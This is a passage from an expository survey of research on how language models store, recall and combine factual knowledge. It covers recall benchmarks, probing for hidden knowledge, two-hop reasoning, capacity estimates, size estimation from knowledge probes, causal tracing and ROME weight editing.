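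The model has encoded the fact, and either of the first two grades is enough to show this. It fails both reverse questions without thinking, so the fact does not count as known in that condition. It passes all four questions with thinking, so Calderon and colleagues would give the fact the profile "recall with thinking". If the last grade had been exactly 0.50, the profile would have been "recall failure", because a grade must exceed 0.50 to pass.

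### What thirteen models could recall

The WikiProfile benchmark has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts. These are the six above and multiple-choice versions of the four that lack context. Calderon and colleagues put the questions to 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 4,160 responses and agreed with Gemini on 98.2 per cent of them.

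The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the models. "Inference without encoding" means the model failed both prompts with context but passed all four questions with thinking enabled.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
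| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But without thinking, frontier models fail to recall 25 to 33 per cent of them, according to the paper's introduction (26 to 34 in the results section). GPT-5.2 falls outside both ranges, even though it is newer than GPT-5. It encodes only 92.1 per cent of the facts and, judging by the table, 35.5 per cent of the facts are encoded but can't be recalled directly.

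Making a model larger mostly helps it encode facts. Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fall from 85 to 23 per cent, while recall failures rise from 13 to 32 per cent. The largest models encode obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recall them less often. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones.

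Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between the formal and casual versions of the questions and found no significant effect of wording. This is surprising because other researchers have often found models sensitive to phrasing.

In models trained to think before they answer, thinking recovers 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that are encoded but not directly known. This is odd, because these facts take no reasoning. In the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models, thinking raised the number of questions that the model got right nearly every time. More varied answers would not do that, though they could make it likelier that at least one of the eight answers is right by luck. When told to reason step by step, the larger Gemma 3 models, which have no special training in thinking, got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, which is what extra variety would produce.

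Thinking might instead help a model work the answer out from other facts. But it helped with only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that were not encoded, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps a model find something it has already stored. The comparison is a bit weaker than it looks, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact was probably trained on little text about the subject, so it would also have fewer related facts to reason from.

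Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Thinking to Recall*, that thinking helps models recall simple facts that they practically can't recall otherwise, though a model that invents facts while thinking is more likely to answer wrongly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that they don't do their best thinking for recall by default, but that training on questions with checkable answers can improve it. A model's failure to recall a fact with its usual settings is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks the fact.

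### Recognising an answer in a list

Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts in reverse than directly. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. This gap is much smaller than in the original reversal experiments, where fine-tuned models scored almost zero in reverse. A likely reason is that many of these facts appear in several places on the web, sometimes in the opposite order. With thinking, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

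The scores also show that direction is only part of the problem. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65 per cent of the facts it had encoded. It could answer questions on about 18 per cent only in the direct order and on 9 per cent only in reverse.

On the multiple-choice questions, however, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Each question had four options, so a model with no usable link between the two names should score little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model that scores well above that has stored something that connects the names, so it would be wrong to call the fact "missing", even if the model never produces the name by itself.

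Calderon and colleagues go further and conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions. That doesn't follow, because a multiple-choice question shows the model both names. One of their questions asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of an earlier group, Friends Again, and the options include the correct answer, Love and Money. A model that has stored only "Love and Money's bassist was Bobby Paterson" can start from that option, recall the bassist and match him to the question, without ever having to recall the band from Paterson's name. Wrong options can also be easy to eliminate. One here is Friends Again, which the question already rules out. The result fits equally well with a single record that works in one direction, or with the two separate records that Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence for in smaller models.

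### Does "encoded" mean stored?

The prompts with context give the model many clues. Half of the contexts are longer than 100 words. The one for Love and Money gives the city and year the band formed and names three members with their instruments, then stops just before the bassist's name. A model that had not stored who played bass in the band might still guess Paterson if it had stored that he was a bassist in Glasgow in the 1980s, and the test would count that guess as a stored fact about the band.

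Calderon and colleagues tried to avoid counting guesses as stored facts by having Gemini select facts that are hard to guess and by ruling out written reasoning. But a model can still combine facts internally, as tests of two-step questions show. Better evidence comes from Gemma 3 1B, which saw the same contexts and encoded only 14.3 per cent of the facts, so the contexts seldom give the answer away to a model that knows little. A large model, though, knows much more that could help it guess. Researchers could measure the problem by using the same prompts for facts about events after the model's training data ends. The model can't have stored those facts, so its score would show how often the test counts a guess as a stored fact.

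The size of the recall gap also depends on the scoring rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model failed each of the four questions for 8 per cent of the facts, and the failures were unrelated. It would answer 92 per cent of the questions correctly but know only 72 per cent of the facts, the same share as Gemini 3 Pro. Real failures overlap, so the true figure would be higher. Comparisons that apply the same rule to both sides, such as popular against obscure facts, are more reliable than the headline percentages. Calderon and colleagues report that the strongest models still encode nearly all the facts even when a grade has to exceed 0.99.

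Using Wikipedia almost certainly raises the encoding scores. Calderon and colleagues chose it because developers are likely to include it in training data, and they used only the opening section of each page. They also dropped questions for which a web search returned several answers or a request for clarification. Even the obscure facts in this benchmark are about subjects with their own Wikipedia page. A score of 98 per cent on them is little evidence of how much a model has stored from local newspapers, specialist manuals or small websites, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other sources.

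### Reading an answer from the activations

Instead of looking for a better prompt, researchers with access to the weights can look for the fact in the activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters hold factual knowledge that doesn't show in their outputs. They needed a measure of knowledge that would work for both. For a question $q$, they collected correct answers $a$ and plausible wrong ones $\tilde a$, gave every answer a score $S$, and counted how often a correct answer beat a wrong one:

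$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it generates the answer or the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked. It can also come from a probe that reads the model's activations. If the probe ranks the answers better than any score from the outputs, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

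To train the probe, they gave the model a question followed by an answer and recorded its activations $h$ from one layer. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability that the answer is correct:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, while the language model's parameters stay fixed. The training set had 2,000 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of about 200 questions. They tested it on about 1,700 new questions, with 1,000 sampled answers for each.

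Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how the measure works. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
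| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gets a perfect score here because only the order of the answers counts, although it gave even the best answer less than a 50 per cent chance of being correct.

Over all the questions, the probe's score was on average 40 per cent higher than the best score from the outputs, with a gap of 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. For 56 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct, so Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer by hand. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any of its samples.

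A probe can do well for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows, most obviously by learning answers from its own training labels. If the labels marked "Yoko Ono" as the correct answer to a question about John Lennon's wife, the probe could learn to favour her name. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed every training question that was also in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was an answer in the test, or vice versa. They don't describe a similar filter for companies, so a manufacturer that is often the right answer may appear in both sets and give the probe a small advantage.

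The choice of wrong answers can also mislead a probe. If researchers make up wrong answers that the model would never give, the probe may learn to spot unlikely text instead of errors. Gekhman and colleagues instead used wrong answers that the model had generated. If they had taken the right answers from questions the model answers correctly and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model has learned about the subject at all. They avoided this by taking both answers from the same question and using only questions the model normally gets right. However, the right answers were the model's most probable outputs, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual tokens more likely. The probe could also have learned to detect this difference.

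Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for hidden knowledge, that the right prompt might bring out the same fact. *Inside-Out* itself contains some evidence for this. For every model and every type of question, asking the model whether an answer was correct revealed more knowledge than measuring the probability that it would generate that answer. This change of prompt accounts for most of the difference between Llama's small gap and the other models' large ones. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparison with every possible score based on a model's outputs, but they tried only three such scores and one wording per question.

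But nobody has shown that a prompt can elicit the 9 per cent, and the two papers used different models and different facts. An experiment could settle the matter by taking the correct answers that the probe ranks first but the model never generates, and either giving the model the opening of the relevant Wikipedia page or letting it reason before it answers. If it then produced most of them, "hidden" would just mean that the original question was a poor cue. Eliciting such facts could make a model more accurate in practice. Gekhman, an author of both papers, and his colleagues raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent by picking the answer that the probe ranked highest among 1,000 samples. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among them.

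### Joining two facts without writing the steps

A model can also recall two facts separately and still fail a question that needs both. To answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", it has to get from *Jaws* to Steven Spielberg and from Spielberg to 1946. If it thinks in writing first, it can write down Spielberg's name and continue from there, but otherwise it has to do both steps internally before it writes the first token of the answer.

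A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model recalled the fact linking the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may correctly answer "the United States" because her name and that country often appear in the same texts, or because it is a good guess. They therefore leave out questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training.

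Using invented facts lets researchers control more tightly what a model has learned. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn how to answer it. They then tested the models on the combined question for the other 243 pairs. The models had learned the single facts and did well when they could write out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models where this could be measured, the correct city was about as probable as a random one from the other answers.

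One possible explanation was that the model stored the facts in the wrong order. A model computes its layers in sequence, so if it stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a later one, it will retrieve Hay's name too late to look up the city. But facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, so this can't explain a complete failure. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway, by training facts like the marriage into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and facts like the birthplace into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy did not improve, and rewarding the model for representing Hay's name at about the tenth of its 32 layers didn't help either.

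Accuracy rose above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, possibly because the model could then learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. It also rose when one of the facts was real. For example, the researchers taught Llama that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No training text could have linked the person to the creator, yet the model answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly. It knew only about 65 per cent of the real facts involved, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions it could have. This is the clearest behavioural evidence that a language model can join two facts without writing out the steps.

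It is still unclear why the model fails to combine two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output Hay, but not in a form it can use to look up the next fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of model internals that fit this idea. In these studies, a model finds the linking name, but its later layers often don't use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built small models that run the same layers twice and pass the linking name to the second run in the form it would have as an input word. When trained to predict only the answer, two of three versions answered almost every question whose linking name had never appeared in a two-step training example, while a standard transformer answered almost none. But when the new models were trained to predict every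 token, as ordinary language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they could still recall both facts.

Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need to recall them, but a model still has to learn how to combine them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this on models trained from scratch. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of those others was born. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. Standard transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

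The large open models of 2026 do much better. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models questions like the one about *Jaws*, with thinking switched off. They used a question only if the model could answer each step separately. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 similar chains, every model answered all the two-step questions correctly. When the models had to recall the facts, they answered 37 to 64 per cent of the two-step questions correctly. For chains of four or more recalled facts, no model got above 12 per cent.

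Even these scores may overstate how well the models combine facts. Detkov and colleagues removed questions whose starting point and answer are directly linked in Wikidata, the source of their facts, but a web page about *Jaws* may still mention the year of Spielberg's birth. They also tested only open models. Balesni and colleagues tested several frontier models of 2024 on real two-step questions and found that all of them did better when they wrote out the steps, though the gap may be narrowing as models grow.

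## Measuring how much a model stores, and finding where

Questions about Oasis or *Jaws* test one fact at a time. They can't show how many facts a model holds in total, because nobody has a full list of the facts in its training data. Researchers therefore train small models on made-up text, so that they know exactly how much information the text contains.

### Two bits per parameter, or 3.6

Information is measured in bits. A fact that picks out one of $n$ equally likely possibilities carries $\log_2 n$ bits. The result of a coin toss carries one bit, and a choice from about a million possibilities carries 20.

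In a 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to ten million people and gave each of them random attributes. A computer program then wrote their biographies in varied English sentences, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The attributes of one person carry 47.59 bits:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
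| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |

The biographies also name the city where each person works, but the employer determines the city, so it adds no information. The model also has to learn which names exist. With ten million people and 160 million possible names, that adds four bits per person, bringing the total to about 516 million bits.

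Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of the GPT-2 type from scratch, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, until each fact had come up 1,000 times. They then worked out how many bits each model had learned per parameter:

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of parameters, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible sets of attributes. The model's average training penalties are $p_1$ for a person's name and $p_2$ for their attributes. If the model predicts the attributes perfectly, $p_2$ is zero and the second term is the full 47.59 bits. If it has narrowed them down to four equally likely sets, $e^{p_2}$ is 4 and the term falls by two bits. Words that carry no facts, such as "received mentorship and guidance", don't count.

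At every size, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the biographies required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned them almost perfectly. The depth and width of the network made little difference. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the biographies of ten million people takes about 258 million parameters.

This figure applies only to very favourable training. When each fact came up only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When useful facts still came up 100 times each but seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text raised this to half. Web text is also full of junk, so a model trained on it probably stores well under 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

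Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training on text with no meaning at all. Each sequence had 64 tokens picked at random from a list of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. No rule can predict such text, and a model can only do better than guessing if it has memorised some of it. The amount memorised is the difference between the length of the data in bits and the length that remains once the model's predictions are used to compress it:

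$$\text{memorised bits} = 704N - \left(-\log_2 P(\text{data})\right),$$

where $N$ is now the number of sequences and $P(\text{data})$ is the probability that the trained model gives to all of them.

As Morris and colleagues added more sequences, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits did not store data.

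The two estimates measure different things, so they don't conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn to read and write the sentences around them. Morris and colleagues count every token, and their models had nothing else to learn. The training also differed. Neither figure is a proven maximum, since a better training method might store more.

A model can also store information and still answer questions about it incorrectly. Allen-Zhu and Li report that capacity was still close to 2 bits per parameter when every biography had a single fixed wording. But a model trained on such text may be able to recite it and answer almost no questions about it.

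Suppose a developer wants a model to hold a billion facts of 20 bits each, or 20 billion bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, the model would need at least 10 billion parameters. If the facts were so rare in the training text that the model stored only 1 bit per parameter, it would need 20 billion. The 3.6-bit figure would give 5.6 billion, but it comes from random strings and is less relevant here.

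By the same arithmetic, a model can keep little of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about one bit for every 520 tokens.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If a given number of facts needs a minimum number of parameters, then a model that knows many obscure facts can't be very small. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses this reasoning to estimate the sizes of closed models. It is a single-author preprint by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, who first posted it in April 2026 and has since revised it.

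The test began with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask when a museum, bridge or university opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one piece of their work. Li chose facts that a model can't work out from other facts, because better reasoning would otherwise look like a larger memory. He removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer, which left 1,311.

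Capacity alone gives only a minimum size, since a large model may have used its parameters for something else. To get an estimate, Li tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.159\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + \text{constant}.$$

On the fitted line, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. The line accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in the open models' scores (R-squared = 0.910). Capacity grows in proportion to size, but accuracy grows much more slowly, because there are far more obscure facts than famous ones and the test samples only a few of them.

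To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three. The 90 per cent prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The sample includes open models of only two sizes at or above a trillion parameters, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion, so the real uncertainty for the largest closed models is wider than this interval.

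Refusals can lower an estimate considerably. An answer of "I don't know" scores nothing, even if the model could have answered correctly. On the fitted line, losing ten percentage points makes a model look less than a quarter of its real size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1, which would make the newer model look about 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15 per cent for its predecessor. Sonnet 4 may well store the facts it declined to give, but the test can't detect them. Li treats estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

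Penalizing wrong answers would reduce the disadvantage of cautious models, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary and greatly affects the results. The first version of the paper deducted a full point for each wrong answer and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code had raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it had not. This mostly helped small models, which often guess wrongly on hard questions, and it flattened the line, so that a high score implied a much larger model. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or incorrect. With both problems corrected, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion, which they did not consider reliable either.

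In his reply, Li wrote that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He tried several reasonable scoring choices, which produced estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty and reports wide intervals, which is an improvement but does not show that the middle of each interval is right.

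A more robust result is that open models of a given size have not become measurably better at these questions over time. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed this under every variation they tried. We would expect this if facts take up a fairly fixed amount of space and better training mostly improves other skills.

### What shared mistakes reveal

The same answers can show whether two models are related. Two unrelated models should rarely make the same mistake about an obscure founding year, because there are many ways to get it wrong. Shared right answers are weaker evidence, since two good models will often both know the answer. Li therefore takes the hard questions that both models answered incorrectly, excluding refusals, and calculates the share on which their answers were identical.

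For GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which probably share the same weights, the share was 56 per cent. For pairs of models from different companies, the median was zero. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which Anthropic has described as an update of Opus 4, gave the same wrong answer to eight of nine such questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 agreed on fewer than 10 per cent, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model or changed it substantially.

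Most of these comparisons use a few dozen questions or fewer, and a high score can have causes other than shared weights. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 shared 38 per cent of their mistakes on 21 questions, but nobody has shown that they share weights. Both may have learned the same errors from the web, or one may have trained on text generated by the other.

### An MLP layer as a set of keys and values

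None of this shows where in the network a fact is. The usual starting point is the MLP layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that its formula can be read as a kind of lookup. Leaving out the constants,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

The key $k_i$ is the set of weights that neuron $i$ applies to $x$, and the value $v_i$ is the neuron's fixed vector. The better $x$ matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds. Suppose a layer has three neurons with match scores of 2, −1 and 0.5. If $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is $2v_1 + 0.5v_3$.

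This only rewrites the formula, and it would also hold for a network with random weights. Geva and colleagues studied what a trained 16-layer model stores there by finding the training passages that best matched each of 160 keys. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Some keys matched passages ending in a particular word, such as "substitutes", while others, mostly in the upper layers, matched passages on a topic, such as television shows.

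They also converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens. One value in the 15th layer ranked "part" first, and "part" was the next word in 46 of the 50 passages that best matched its key, including "owing in large part". Such clear cases are rare. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token was the next word in its key's best-matching passage at most 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

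More importantly for the question of storage, each prediction came from adding up hundreds of values. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every individual neuron. Most of the published examples are also phrases and topics, so the experiment provides little evidence about where a fact like the capital of France would be stored. The key-value reading remains common, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what the layer does.

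### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts directly. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject of a fact and then checks which activations are enough to bring the answer back. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save all its activations.
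2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one position and one layer put back the vector saved in step 1. Let the model finish the computation and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

If the probabilities in the three runs were 60, 5 and 35 per cent, the noise would have lowered the probability by 55 percentage points and the restored vector would have raised it by 30. The researcher repeats the third step for every position and layer to map where restoring the vector raises the probability most.

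Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Two places on the map stood out. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

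By layer 15, however, that vector contains everything the earlier layers have added to it. A large recovery shows that useful information is present by then, but not which component supplied it. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the MLP and attention layers' contributions separately. At the last token of the name, the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention contributions 1.6.

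They also restored the whole vector while holding the MLP layers at that position to their noisy outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, which indicates that they had worked by giving the middle MLP layers the right input. Vectors from higher layers still worked, presumably because they already contained what the MLP layers had added.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recognise the subject and add its properties, such as the city it is in, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. These results are averages, and *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many individual factual traces do not show this division of roles between the middle and last layers.

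### Changing a fact by changing the weights

If a middle MLP layer holds the fact, it should be possible to change the fact by editing that layer. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to do this. ROME treats the layer's second weight matrix $W$ as a table that returns a value vector $Wk$ for each key vector $k$. Here $k$ contains the activations of all the layer's neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues give each neuron its own key.

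To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first find its key $k_*$ by averaging the layer's activations at the end of the name over 50 short random texts that precede it. They then search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the building does not turn into something else. In simplified form, the new matrix is

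$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}.$$

For the Space Needle's key, this returns exactly $v_*$. A subject whose key is at right angles to $k_*$ gets the same output as before. But if the two keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, the other subject receives 60 per cent of the change. The full method corrects for this by using statistics from Wikipedia text to steer the change away from directions that many other keys use.

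On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8 per cent afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 per cent, so this score does not show that ROME had found where the model stored the fact. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder test, in which ROME's edits carried over to other wordings and left answers about other subjects mostly unchanged.

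In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues questioned whether a successful edit shows where a model stores a fact. An edit can succeed in a layer picked out by tracing even if another layer would have worked as well or better. They found that the layer where tracing gave the strongest effect for a fact did not predict the layer where editing that fact worked best.

Every layer adds its output to the same running vector, so an edit to one layer can overrule a fact that came from elsewhere. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact. If so, writing "Paris" into one of them shows that the layer can hold the Space Needle's location, but not that it held "Seattle" before the edit. Tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry the fact during a normal run, but it can't be used to choose which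 weights to change.

The edits also fail to spread to facts that follow from them. If an edit changes the model's answer for the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, the model should also name Canada when asked which country has Rome as its capital. If an edit makes the model give "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache, it should give the same answer for someone whose teeth hurt. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B for these two kinds of consistency, called symmetry and synonymy, and found much lower scores than for the edited statement itself. The paper concludes that ROME changes a link between particular words and not a piece of knowledge.

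The failure of symmetry is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the reversal curse also affects facts learned in ordinary training. The failure with synonyms is stronger evidence, because models usually handle rewordings of facts they learned in training. An edit that doesn't carry over to synonyms has probably missed part of what the model had stored.

### One place for each fact, or many

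The capacity estimates make it unlikely that each fact has its own neuron. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-2 XL could hold about 156 million facts of 20 bits, or roughly 500 for each of its 307,200 neurons. Ordinary training probably stores less than that, but even a hundredth of it would be several facts per neuron. ROME edits are also spread out, and can alter all 10.2 million weights in a layer's second matrix, most of them very slightly.

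Attention layers can store facts too, though they seem to need more repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models with no MLP layers, and after 1,000 exposures to each fact these still stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, leaving out the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. A normal model, which has both kinds of layer, may still store most facts in the MLP layers.

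The main evidence from 2026 comes from mixture-of-experts models. These replace each MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and pass each token through only a few of them. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the total number of parameters predicted these models' scores better than the number active for each token, with an R-squared of 0.67 against 0.41. Li thinks this suggests that the facts are spread across all the experts. Sturb and LawrenceC caution that the gap looks larger than it is because the models have similar numbers of active parameters. In the data from the paper's first version, the typical error in estimated size was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

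Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments support the same conclusion. Their models with 32 experts used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each token, yet ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge. Most of the stored knowledge must therefore have been in experts that were inactive for any given token.

Both results concern a model's facts as a whole, so they would look the same whether each fact were spread over many experts or stored in just one, with different experts holding different facts. Researchers could distinguish these cases by training a mixture-of-experts model on invented biographies and switching off one expert at a time. If each fact is stored in one expert, switching off an expert should erase some people's details and leave the rest intact. If each fact is spread over many experts, it should make the model slightly less certain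 about nearly everyone.

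## Reading neurons and learned features

If GPT-2 XL stored as much as the capacity estimates allow, each of its neurons would help to store hundreds of facts. A neuron could still have one recognisable role. One that responds to mentions of the *Titanic*, for instance, might help the model recall the ship's owner, its route and the year it sank. If most neurons are like this, researchers can study a model one neuron at a time. Most of the field came to believe that most neurons instead respond to a jumble of unrelated things, and that researchers therefore first have to find a better unit to study. In late 2026 a dispute began over whether that belief was a mistake.

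### How to interpret a neuron

Researchers usually work in four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and save the passages where the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Write a short description of what those passages have in common. Another language model often does this.
3. Give the description to a judge who has not seen the activations, and check whether the judge can predict them on new text.
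4. Ablate the neuron, which means setting its activation to zero, and check that the model's predictions change where the description applies and stay the same elsewhere.

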